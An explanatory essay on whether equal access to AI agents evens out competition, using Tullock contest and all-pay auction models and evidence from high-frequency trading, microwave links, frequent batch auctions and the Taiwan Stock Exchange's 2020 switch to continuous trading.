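# Does giving everyone an AI agent equalize or concentrate advantage in competitive arenas?

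## When equal tools produce equal results, and when they do not

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over several steps for a person or firm, called its principal. Agents can now trade, haggle, apply for jobs and submit papers, and access to them is spreading. Giving everyone the same agent sometimes makes competition more equal, because nobody has an edge from a better tool. The effect depends largely on the arena, meaning any setting with fixed rules in which people or their agents compete for something scarce. In some arenas equal tools leave the old ranking unchanged, and in others they even out the odds of winning without making any contestant better off.

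An agent's work for its principal also varies by arena. In ordinary markets, *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) says that agents search, negotiate and transact directly, and that their main effect is to cut transaction costs, the time and trouble of making a deal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) adds chores that most people never get round to, such as challenging an unfair charge. On a stock exchange, the job can be simply to act fastest, as in latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information before other traders update their prices. Where people compete for attention, as with job vacancies, journal submissions and funding calls, the agent writes and submits, and the scarce resource is readers' time.

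Delegating a negotiation requires more trust. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, notes that someone who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle hands over the authority to bind them, their private information and a stake in the result. An agent that reveals the lowest price the user would accept has probably cost them money. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining in supply chains, notes that the agent's offers and acceptances directly determine the terms and the surplus, the gain from a trade that buyer and seller divide through the price. A bad agent can give surplus to the other side, or destroy it by stalling or accepting a deal worse than no deal.

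### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, sort the ways in which people can be unequal in agents into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. This depends on whether an agent is on sale and legal, and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. It also depends on practical matters such as price, language, digital skill and usability. Someone with access to a language model may still lack a working agent, because the software that lets a model act is complex and only a few providers supply it. Pattison and colleagues note that platforms' terms of service, and laws that long predate AI agents, let platforms block or quietly degrade a user's agent, so a person may have an excellent agent and still be unable to use it there.

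Quality is how well a single agent performs. Sharp and colleagues break it into core intelligence, speed, reliability, the use of outside tools, and disposition. An agent can be strong in one of these and weak in another, and intelligence is of little use to an agent that cannot reach the database that holds the answer. An aggressive disposition may help in haggling and hurt in customer service. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the agents on two sides of a contest or deal.

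Quantity is the number of agents a principal can run. Many agents can try many paths at once, and several modest agents sometimes outperform a single better one, though the returns fall sharply when the agents are close copies of each other. Sharp and colleagues think quantity distinguishes agents from earlier technology, because running a hundred of them is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool.

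Even if everyone had the same number of the same agent, results could still differ, because people bring different knowledge to the task and supervise the agent more or less well. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, provides some experimental evidence for this. It found large differences in what it calls machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. The agents had no access to their users' characteristics, yet users' gender and personality still explained a substantial part of the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from dealings between humans. It is unclear how long these differences will last. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as interfaces improve, but knowing what one wants and saying so clearly is not really a technical skill.

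### Compared with what?

None of this shows that agents make competition less equal than it is now. People already differ in how good their lawyers and brokers are and how much free time they have. Pattison and colleagues note that this kind of help now goes mainly to the wealthy. A tenant whose agent is worse than the landlord's may lose most disputes but still win more than they did alone against the landlord's lawyer.

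Experiments that pit strong agents against weak ones, such as Anthropic's office marketplace Project Deal, can show that the better agent gets the better deal. To show that agents widened a gap between people, they would also have to measure how the same people fared without agents.

Societies tolerate large disparities in legal and financial advice, but Sharp and colleagues raise the possibility that the scalability and autonomy of agents call for a stricter standard than this baseline. The concern has some merit. A brilliant lawyer has limited hours and must turn clients away, while whoever pays can run thousands of copies of the same agent, so the present gap has a limit that a gap in agents may not. That is a good reason to watch how large the new gap becomes, though the comparison should still include the gap that existed before agents.

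### Winning, keeping and spending

"Advantage" is also ambiguous. It can mean a side's share of wins or its net gain, which is the value of what it wins on average minus what it spends on competing. A society may care less about either than about the total that everyone spends, which can rise while the shares of wins become more equal.

Economists study this last quantity in work on rent, which is income that comes from a favourable position, such as being first, rather than from producing something of value. Rent dissipation occurs when contestants use up the value of a prize by spending to win it. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, trace the idea to the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1967 classed theft with tariffs and monopoly. Theft itself only moves money from the victim to the thief, but society loses the time and resources that all the would-be thieves, including the unsuccessful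 ones, used beforehand.

Some competitive effort is useful. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests over something that already exists, such as a monopoly right, from contests for research grants or contracts, where the effort itself may be valuable. An extra week on a grant proposal may improve the research, but rewording a CV for the fortieth vacancy probably has no such benefit.

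Spending on rent seeking is hard to observe, as Hillman and Long stress, and successful rent seekers tend to attribute their success to their own competence. Economists therefore rely on models. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) lists the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction among the three canonical models, and these two are enough to show why equal tools have such different effects.

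### Effort as a lottery ticket

In the Tullock contest a player's chance of winning is that player's effort divided by total effort, as if each unit of effort bought a ticket. Take two players, a prize worth V to both, and efforts x₁ and x₂ that cost c₁ and c₂ per unit. Player 1 chooses x₁ to maximise

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − c₁·x₁.

The best choice is the point at which one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs. For the two players that gives

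V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

Dividing one condition by the other gives x₁/x₂ = c₂/c₁, so a player with half the unit cost makes twice the effort. Player 1 therefore wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and each player spends the same sum, V·c₁·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². Corchón derives the winning probability for any number of players. Hillman and Long get the equivalent result for players who value the prize differently, since doubling a player's costs has the same effect on the odds as halving the prize's value to that player.

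If the costs are 1 and 2, the stronger player wins two thirds of the time. Each player spends 2/9 of the prize V, for a total of 4/9. After expenses, the stronger player keeps 4/9 of V on average and the weaker player keeps 1/9.

If both players get an agent that halves the cost of effort, both double their effort and the increases cancel, so the odds, the spending and the gains stay the same. Only the person who reads or judges the entries notices a difference, because they now have twice as much material to review for the same prize.

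If an agent instead helps only the weaker player and lowers that player's cost to 1, the odds become even and total spending rises to half of V. The weaker player's net gain more than doubles, from 1/9 to 1/4 of V, while the stronger player's falls from 4/9 to 1/4. Their combined gain falls slightly because players spend more when the contest is close.

Conversely, if the cost ratio widens to four to one, the stronger player wins four times in five and total spending drops to 8/25 of V. Spending falls because the weaker player has nearly given up, so low spending here does not mean the contest is fair.

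Whether agents appear to equalize advantage also depends on the baseline. Suppose the ratio today is four to one, because only one side can afford a lawyer, and agents bring it down to two to one. The weaker side's share of wins rises from a fifth to a third. An observer who saw only the second situation would report that the stronger side wins twice as often as the weaker one, and might well blame the agents.

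Agents can also bring in people who did not compete before. With n equal players, total spending is V·(n − 1)/n, which again does not depend on the unit cost. It is half the prize with two players and nine tenths with ten. When players are unequal, those with high costs make no effort. Against two players with a cost of 1, a third stays out if their cost is 2 or more. If an agent lowers that cost to 1.5, the third player enters and wins one time in seven, but keeps only about 2% of V on average after expenses. Total spending rises from 50% to 61% of V, and the other two players each keep about 18% on average, down from 25%.

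### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, luck does not affect who wins. No contestant can recover their effort, and the one who exerts the most takes the whole prize, however small the margin. A race to reach an exchange first is close to this. Hillman and Long show that the all-pay auction is the limiting case of the Tullock contest as the outcome becomes ever more sensitive to differences in effort.

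No pair of fixed efforts is stable in this game, because a rival can always slightly exceed a known effort, so the players randomise. With costs of 1 and 2 per unit of effort, the weaker player will never exceed an effort of V/2, which would cost the full value of the prize. The stronger player could match that effort at a cost of V/2 and keep the other half of the prize, and V/2 is also the stronger player's average gain in equilibrium. The weaker player sits out half the time, wins one contest in four and breaks even on average. If both costs are 1, both players have the same ceiling. Each spends V/2 on average, so their combined spending equals the prize and each has an average net gain of zero.

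| Contest | Unit costs | Stronger side's share of wins | Stronger side's net gain | Weaker side's net gain | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock | 1 and 4 | 80% | 0.64 V | 0.04 V | 0.32 V |
| Tullock | 1 and 2, or ½ and 1 | 67% | 0.44 V | 0.11 V | 0.44 V |
| Tullock | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.25 V | 0.25 V | 0.50 V |
| All-pay | 1 and 4 | 88% | 0.75 V | 0 | 0.25 V |
| All-pay | 1 and 2, or ½ and 1 | 75% | 0.50 V | 0 | 0.50 V |
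| All-pay | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | V |

In the all-pay auction, then, a perfectly equalising agent doubles the weaker player's wins, from a quarter to a half, but adds nothing to that player's income. The income gap closes only because the contest now uses up what the stronger player used to keep. This is a success for equality when measured by wins, but a loss when measured by money, unless the effort produced something useful.

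Every amount in the table is a fraction of V, so a rule that makes being first a tenth as valuable also cuts the spending and the gains to a tenth, whatever agents the players have.

The models are simple, and their result that levelling the players raises total spending is less robust than it looks. Kirkegaard (2010) shows that in a two-player all-pay auction, this result depends on the players knowing each other's strength. If there is any uncertainty about it, making one of two equal players slightly stronger increases total spending.

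The claim that a general cut in costs changes nothing also comes from the Tullock formula, in which only the ratio of efforts matters. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models a large contest in which a fixed share of entrants win, luck enters as random noise, and costs rise with the square of effort. The share of the prize that contestants spend competing is then inversely proportional to the cost parameter, so halving that parameter for everyone doubles the share. In such a contest, giving everyone a cheap agent leaves contestants worse off as a group.

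### What agents do to the ratio

For each arena, then, one has to ask whether the agent cuts everyone's costs alike, narrows the ratio between them or widens it.

There is evidence that AI narrows gaps in performance. Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but these studies looked at people using a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect would survive once agents run whole workflows. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) finds narrowing in a theoretical model. Contestants divide their effort between two activities, one of which is creative work, which is easier for able people. While AI is weak, everyone still does some creative work, so able contestants rank higher. Beyond a certain level of AI capability, able and less able contestants perform equally well. They then have even odds of ranking higher,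 so employers can no longer use the ranking to find talent.

Agents could just as plausibly widen the gap between competitors. Providers charge more for stronger reasoning and faster responses, individuals may be unable to afford to run many agents, and a dominant firm can give its agents data that no rival has. But Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from paying more may taper off, in which case a cheap agent would be good enough for most purposes.

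What counts as a "good enough" agent depends on the arena. One proposal, universal basic agency, would entitle every citizen to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others can deploy stronger or more numerous ones. That seems the right target for claiming a benefit that the state owes to anyone who fills in the form correctly. But in a contest for a single prize, the outcome depends on how each side's agents compare, so a guaranteed minimum does little for someone whose opponent has moved further ahead.

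Costs already appear to be falling for everyone in research funding. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a dramatic surge in proposals, associated with extensive use of AI, and suggests that the cost of effort may come close to zero. In the Tullock contest, total spending would stay the same, because applicants would submit more and more proposals as the cost of each one fell. Real applicants cannot do this indefinitely, because the funder eventually runs out of reviewers or restricts the number of proposals. That limit then affects applicants' odds more than their agents do.

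A restriction of this kind can by itself equalize players' chances of winning, even when their costs remain unequal. Hillman and Long review models of the all-pay auction with a ceiling on effort. If the ceiling is low enough, every player makes the maximum effort allowed. With costs of 1 and 2 per unit of effort, a prize worth V and a ceiling of V/10, each player wins half the time. Compared with the same contest without a ceiling, the stronger player's expected payoff falls from 0.5 V to 0.4 V, the weaker player's rises from zero to 0.3 V, and expected total spending falls from 0.5 V to 0.3 V. A stock exchange that processes orders strictly in order of arrival sets no such ceiling on speed.

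## High-frequency trading: the race for speed in share markets

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, usually with their own money. They spend heavily on speed, and their race is close to an all-pay auction, since every firm pays but only the fastest wins. The leading firms can buy much the same equipment, so share markets are a good place to see what happens when competitors have equal tools.

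Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. In a limit order, a trader specifies a share, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and the worst price they will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the book as a quote, which anyone may accept until the trader cancels it. Suppose a firm offers to buy a share at £9.98 and to sell it at £10.02. The 4p gap is the bid-ask spread. Investors who want to trade immediately pay 2p more than the midpoint of £10.00 when buying and get 2p less when selling. The firm earns that 2p for supplying liquidity, which means giving others the chance to trade at once.

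The exchange processes orders and cancellations one at a time, in order of arrival. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, trace this design to the era of human trading. Two brokers who shouted at the same moment on a trading floor had effectively arrived together, but a computer always puts one order first.

### How a snipe works

Suppose public news raises the value of the share from £10.00 to £10.10. The news is typically a jump in the price of an index future, a contract whose value follows a share index. The firm's offer to sell at £10.02 is now 8p too cheap, so its computer sends a cancellation.

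Rival firms have seen the same news. Each sends an order to buy at £10.02, usually marked "immediate or cancel" so it lapses if it cannot trade at once. If the owner's cancellation arrives first, the rivals get nothing. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival pays £10.02 for a share worth £10.10, and the quote's owner loses 8p and receives a message that the cancellation came too late. Trading against an outdated quote before its owner can cancel it is called sniping.

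The owner of a quote can be sniped even when it is as fast as its rivals. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models a market in which N equally fast firms see the news at the same instant. One firm owns the quote and tries to cancel it, while the other N − 1 try to snipe it by buying first. Every message has the same chance of being processed first, so the quote is sniped with probability (N − 1)/N, which is half the time with two firms and nine times in ten with ten. Giving more firms the same speed makes the owner more likely to be sniped, because it still sends one cancellation against a growing number of attempts to buy.

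### Why the rent survives equal access

Firms that post quotes expect these losses and set the spread to cover them. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, gives the size of the effect. Suppose public news moves the share's value by 10p once for every four trades by ordinary investors, and let h be half the spread in pence. For each piece of news, the quote's owner collects 4h from investors and loses 10 − h to any successful sniper, so the owner expects to earn

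4h − (10 − h)·(N − 1)/N.

Each sniper expects to earn (10 − h)/N. A fast firm can choose either role, so competition moves the spread until both roles earn the same expected profit. Setting the two expressions equal gives 4h = 10 − h, so h = 2 regardless of the number of firms.

| Per piece of news | 2 equally fast firms | 10 equally fast firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival snipes the quote | 50% | 90% |
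| Cost to an investor of one immediate trade | 2p | 2p |
| Expected income of each fast firm | 4p | 0.8p |
| Expected income of all fast firms together | 8p | 8p |

The four investors pay 2p each, and the fast firms divide the resulting 8p. Ten firms share exactly what two firms shared before.

The firms also have to pay for their speed. If being fast costs each firm 4p per piece of news, the market can support two firms, and if the cost falls to 0.8p it can support ten. Either way, the firms spend a total of 8p on speed and none makes a profit. Cheaper speed gives more firms a chance to win, but investors still pay the same rent through the spread. Making speed free for everyone would stop the spending only until some firm bought a further improvement, because even a tiny lead wins every race.

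Slower firms can post quotes too. Aquilina and colleagues extend the model to include them and find that fast firms always snipe their stale quotes. In the example above, a slow firm would collect 8p from investors and lose 8p to snipers, so it would break even at the same spread.

Budish and colleagues also tested the idea on prices from 2005 to 2011. They compared S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two are nearly the same asset, but over a few milliseconds their prices stop moving together, and a fast firm can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They concluded that competition "has only raised the bar for how fast one has to be". The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, which is $4 on a futures contract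 that pays $50 a point.

They valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. That figure is a poor guide to the market as a whole, since nobody knew how many similar trades there were or how much of the spread they accounted for. In the model, sniping is the only reason for a spread, but real firms also need the spread to cover losses to traders with private information.

### Counting the races in London

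Sniping is hard to measure because ordinary exchange records contain only the orders and cancellations that changed the order book, so they omit failed attempts. A researcher can see that someone bought at an old price, but not that three others tried to do so a few microseconds (millionths of a second) later.

Aquilina and colleagues got round this by using the exchange's message data, which contain every request traders sent and every reply, including notices that an order had expired or a cancellation was too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover nine weeks of 2015 and the large and medium-sized companies in the FTSE 350 index.

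The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, and never more than half a millisecond apart.

Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order. Races in the average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

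The average race was worth about £2, or slightly more than half a tick (the smallest amount by which a price can change). About a fifth of races were unprofitable when the shares are valued one second later. Racing therefore pays only for a firm that can win thousands of times.

Most conceivable AI agents could not compete at these speeds. A private investor's agent that needed a tenth of a second to respond would be about ten thousand times too slow. It could still post quotes for the investor, but fast firms would snipe them every time, as they do the slow owner's.

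### Who loses to whom

Six firms won 82% of the London races. They also made up most of the losers, as one would expect when a few well-matched firms keep racing each other.

The same six firms did about 80% of the sniping (trading against outdated quotes) but posted only about 42% of the quotes that were sniped. So the fast firms often snipe each other, but on balance they take money from slower participants. Four of the six were especially inclined to snipe rather than post quotes.

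Owners cancelled in time in only about one race in ten. The average race had just over three participants, so an owner as fast as the rest would have succeeded in roughly three in ten. Many owners were evidently too slow to appear in the race at all, since the average race contained three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel.

The owners recover their losses from anyone who trades at their quotes. Aquilina and colleagues put the profits from races at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value traded outside races. The average spread that traders paid was just over 3 basis points, so they estimate that a market design without latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. That would save about 50p on a £10,000 purchase and about £53,000 on £1 billion of trades by a pension fund.

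The sums at stake in Britain scale up to about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues used the relation between race profits, trading volume and volatility in London to estimate a total of about $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on the length of the time window used to define a race. The $5 billion figure is rough because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. It may also understate the total at stake because it leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options.

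An early paper by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko identifies the losers more directly, for American index futures in August 2010. High-frequency traders earned most of their profits from other short-term traders, labelled "opportunistic" in the paper, and smaller amounts from institutions, small private traders and slower market makers (firms whose business is quoting prices to buy and sell). But these results cover all high-frequency profits, including those from ordinary market making.

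### Being faster than the others

If winning depends on arriving first, a firm's speed relative to its rivals should matter more than its absolute speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), using regulatory data that identify the traders in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They followed 16 high-frequency firms and measured how quickly each could send a new order after someone had traded against one of its quotes.

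The fastest firm's delay fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The top five as a group started at more than 1,280 microseconds and had nearly caught up with the leader by 2014. Yet differences in revenue tracked the firms' speed ranking rather than their absolute speed. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than the others. Their advantage came from capturing more trading opportunities, not from better judgement about which trades to make.

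Fast firms might also be better run in other ways, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, Baron and colleagues studied what happened when the Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation in 2011 and again in 2012. Colocation lets traders keep their computers beside the exchange's own. The upgrades moved some firms up the speed ranking and others down. They report that the firms that moved up performed better afterwards, which is good evidence that a higher speed rank itself increases what a firm earns.

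New firms were free to enter and some did, but the top firms' share of revenue stayed high for all five years. The newcomers were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. A firm at the 90th percentile took in about 61,000 kronor a day from these shares, while the median firm took in about 7,000.

In the model of Budish and colleagues, identical firms spend the entire rent on speed. The leading firms in the Swedish market may have kept a good part of it. Baron and colleagues could observe revenue but not costs, so they checked the public accounts of five large firms and found no sign that higher revenue went with higher costs. This evidence is thin, but it fits an all-pay auction between unequal players, in which the stronger player keeps a profit.

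### Rain, and a fast signal for sale

The best evidence on equal access comes from the route between Chicago and New York, where the first microwave network began operating at the end of 2010. Microwaves travel through air faster than light travels through glass fibre. According to slides for *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2017), a signal took 8 milliseconds on an old cable, 6.5 on the best new cable and 4.5 on the microwave link. The speed of light sets a minimum of about 4. The American communications regulator restricted the number of licences, so only a small group of trading firms had the fastest link in 2011 and 2012.

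Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route disrupts the signal. The firms' systems then switch automatically to cable, and the firms lose their advantage over other traders until the weather clears. In the published version of their study, Shkilko and Sokolov confirm that New York prices responded to Chicago two milliseconds later in bad weather, which is the difference in transmission time between the two technologies. During these interruptions, quote owners' losses to traders who act on new information before they can (adverse selection) fell by up to 6.7%, and trading costs fell by up to 5.2%.

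Since nobody chooses the weather, this is a stronger design than a comparison of fast and slow markets. Rain might also affect traders' moods, so in an earlier draft Shkilko and Sokolov looked at times when it rained heavily in Ohio, which all the networks cross, while Chicago and New York were almost dry. The effects were still there. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the route, had no effect.

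The simple model does not predict the drop in trading costs, because its spread is the same whether the quote's owner is fast or slow. One possible reason for the mismatch is that any firm in the model could snipe instead, so it must earn as much from quoting as it could from sniping. A firm that only posts quotes gives up no sniping profit. If such firms set the spread in the earlier example, a move from slow owners to ten equally fast firms would lower the cost of an immediate trade from 2p to about 1.84p. The saving would shrink as more firms became fast, because the quote's owner would be less likely to escape being sniped. Shkilko and Sokolov suggest another reason: some traders withhold their quotes while others have a speed advantage, and return when that advantage disappears. In their draft, costs fell by more than the decline in adverse selection alone would explain.

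Until the winter of 2012–13, microwave companies sold capacity on their networks to a few selected traders. That winter, the network company McKay Brothers began selling the latest Chicago and New York prices through Quincy Data to anyone who paid a subscription. According to the draft, the fee was nominal and the service was at least as fast as the private networks. Other providers soon copied the offer.

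This is close to a test of what happens when everyone gets the fast tool. Shkilko and Sokolov compared 100 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share, in the three months from September 2012 and the three months from February 2013. After allowing for changes in expected market volatility, they found that trading costs fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Adverse selection and price swings fell by somewhat less, while the number of trades and trading volume rose. In 2013 and 2014, rain no longer had any measurable effect on these markets, which suggests that the private networks had lost their advantage.

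The comparison before and after the sale is weaker evidence than the rain, because anything else that changed in the markets that winter could have affected the result. But both comparisons give the same result, and the published article also reports that the lasting removal of speed gaps increased the gains from trade. Wider access to a fast tool therefore did some good here, including lowering trading costs for investors who never subscribed. The study does not measure how the sale changed individual firms' profits, so it cannot show whether the former leaders lost their income or found another way to stay ahead.

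Firms could certainly gain speed in other ways. The draft mentions American traders moving from microwaves to laser links, which cope better with bad weather, and a proposed tower in Britain, nearly as tall as the Eiffel Tower, to speed up signals to Europe. Around 2015, the head of an American high-frequency firm told a co-author of the London study that seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the speed race. The subscription had equalized one link, but firms could still compete on everything between the arrival of the signal and the arrival of the order.

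### The case for electronic trading

Defenders of high-frequency trading can point to a large fall in trading costs since computers replaced people on trading floors. Faster technology can also protect traders who post quotes. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest Swedish firms earned more both on the quotes they posted and on the quotes they traded against. Another Swedish study, by Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan, found that demand for the faster colocation service came mainly from liquidity suppliers, and that liquidity improved as a result. Bill Harts, an industry lobbyist, went further in 2016 and called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

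Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic markets have lowered trading costs overall, though they note that most of the decline came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, from automating a slow and expensive process. They also agree that sniping costs ordinary households too little to affect their savings decisions. But they object that large investors pay noticeably more to trade, and that a small number of firms earn billions of dollars a year and have a strong incentive to defend the present rules.

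The two sides are partly answering different questions, because computerised trading can be cheap without an exchange processing messages one at a time. An exchange could keep the automation but collect orders over a short interval and clear them together, in a frequent batch auction. Being five microseconds faster than other traders would then rarely matter.

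## Batch auctions as a remedy, and Taiwan's switch away from them

Budish and colleagues propose replacing the continuous limit order book with frequent batch auctions, held every tenth of a second, for example. Firms could still buy faster equipment, but the exchange would treat all orders from the same interval as simultaneous and clear them at one price.

### One auction, step by step

During the interval, traders can send, change and cancel orders. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2014), in *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions*, specify sealed bids, so nobody sees other traders' new orders before the auction. When the interval ends, the exchange calculates how many shares buyers would buy and sellers would sell at each possible price. It then executes every trade at the price that allows the most shares to change hands. Unfilled orders stay in for the next auction unless traders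 cancel them.

Suppose buyers have bid for 300 shares at up to £10.03 each, 200 at up to £10.01 and 400 at up to £9.99. Sellers have offered 200 shares at £9.98 or more, 250 at £10.01 or more and 300 at £10.04 or more.

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.99 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.00 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.01 | 500 | 450 | 450 |
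| £10.02 | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| £10.03 | 300 | 450 | 300 |

The auction clears at £10.01. Sellers who would have accepted £9.98 receive 3p more per share. Buyers who would have paid £10.03 get all 300 of their shares for 2p less than their limit, which leaves 150 shares for the buyers at £10.01, who wanted 200. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading rules, explains that the proposed design divides such leftovers pro rata, so each of these buyers gets three quarters of what they asked for, regardless of who asked first.

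Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022), a trading firm's study of Taiwan, warns that pro rata division may encourage traders to send larger orders than they need. Traders do have that incentive, but one who inflates an order may have to buy all of it, and bidding a penny more is usually a simpler way to avoid rationing.

### How much of a speed lead survives

In the earlier example, a firm's offer to sell at £10.02 goes stale when news raises the share's value to £10.10. If the exchange holds an auction every T seconds and the firm reacts d seconds later than its fastest rival, the firm can still cancel in time when the news comes early in the interval. It risks selling at the old price only when the news comes so late that the rival's order makes the auction and the cancellation misses it. That window is d seconds long. News is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so it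 falls in the window with probability d/T, as long as d is shorter than T.

A lead of 100 microseconds in a 100-millisecond interval therefore matters one time in a thousand, whereas in a continuous book it decides every race. The usual winning margin in London, 5 to 10 microseconds, would matter at most once in 10,000 times. In the continuous market with ten equally fast firms, rivals sniped a firm's stale quote nine times in ten, but with batch auctions the firm always has time to cancel.

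Batching also protects an owner who fails to cancel. Suppose the offer is for 1,000 shares and two fast firms each want all of them. In a continuous book, the first to arrive buys them at £10.02. In an auction, a firm that bids £10.02 gets nothing if the other bids £10.03, so each has a reason to bid up to about £10.10, where no profit remains. The slow owner then sells at the new value and loses nothing. The firms compete on price instead of speed, provided that at least two of them have seen the news before the auction.

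Batch auctions offer less protection where leads last for seconds, because d/T is larger. If an AI agent answers a public announcement 18 seconds before its rival and the interval is 60 seconds, d/T is 18/60, so the agent keeps 30% of its edge. With an auction every tenth of a second, it would keep all of its edge, because 180 auctions would take place before the rival replied. Reducing the edge to a thousandth of its size would take an interval of five hours, which may be acceptable for goods that can wait, but hardly for shares.

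Batching also does not remove an advantage in forecasting or judgement. Suppose an agent works out from an ambiguous company report that a share is worth £10.10, while everyone else still believes £10.00. Giving the others another tenth of a second, or another minute, will not change their minds, so they do not bid up the price and the agent buys cheaply. Advantages of this kind are probably larger than those from speed. Aquilina and colleagues attribute about a third of adverse selection costs in London to latency arbitrage, and the rest comes from trades with someone who knew or understood something the quote's owner did not.

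### Taiwan's version

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions long before anyone proposed them as a remedy for the speed race. In the early 1990s it matched orders every two minutes, and by the end of 2014 it had gradually shortened the interval to five seconds. By then it was the only one of the world's 20 largest exchanges that did not trade continuously. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading for all shares.

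Taiwan's design resembled the one that Budish and colleagues recommend, but its interval was five seconds rather than a tenth of a second. It also kept time priority within each batch, so in the example above, the 150 shares left at £10.01 would have gone to the buyers who sent their orders first.

This made speed valuable even without sniping. Tseng (2024), in *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume*, examined orders for 240 Taiwanese shares around two of the cuts to the batch interval, from 20 to 15 seconds in 2013 and from 10 to 5 seconds at the end of 2014. Institutions sent most of their new orders in the first second of each batch, apparently to get a good place in the queue. They also cancelled many orders in that second as they reacted to the previous auction's results. Individuals placed orders evenly throughout the interval. So an exchange that wants to stop rewarding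 speed has to change how it breaks ties as well as when it executes trades.

### Did continuous trading raise costs?

The 2020 switch is the best available test of the two designs on a large exchange. If Budish and colleagues are right, continuous trading should have increased sniping and trading costs.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies before and after the switch. The pandemic had thrown markets into turmoil that March, so a simple comparison would have mixed its effects with those of the switch. They therefore used a difference-in-differences design, matching each Taiwanese share with a similar Korean one and subtracting the change in Korea from the change in Taiwan. This assumes that the pandemic affected both markets in much the same way. They also excluded February, March and April 2020 from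 their main comparison.

Adverse selection, measured by how far the price moved against the quote's owner in the 15 seconds after a trade, rose by 36%. The effective spread, which measures what traders pay for immediate execution, rose by 5.1%. The results held with the skipped months included.

Citadel Securities compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as the benchmark, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

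| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | Korea, matched share by share | Hong Kong as a whole |
| Periods compared | Nov 2019 to Jan 2020 and May to July 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down about 5%, inferred from price swings |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across five price levels |
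| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15 percentage points more than in Hong Kong |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |

The sharpest disagreement is over costs, where Citadel Securities has the weaker method. An auction market publishes no ordinary spread, so the firm used price swings over two minutes as a substitute. These averaged about 1.5 basis points before the switch. Indriawan and colleagues reconstructed the old spread from the orders left unfilled after each auction, and found that traders in the largest shares paid an effective spread of about 22 basis points. Citadel's figure is about a fifteenth of that, so it may not be measuring the spread.

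The claimed savings are also small. Citadel Securities put them at between 550 million and 1.36 billion New Taiwan dollars a year. That is between 0.08 and 0.2 basis points of the value of all the shares traded, or NT$8 to NT$20 on a purchase worth NT$1 million. The cost increase that Indriawan and colleagues found is about 1.1 basis points.

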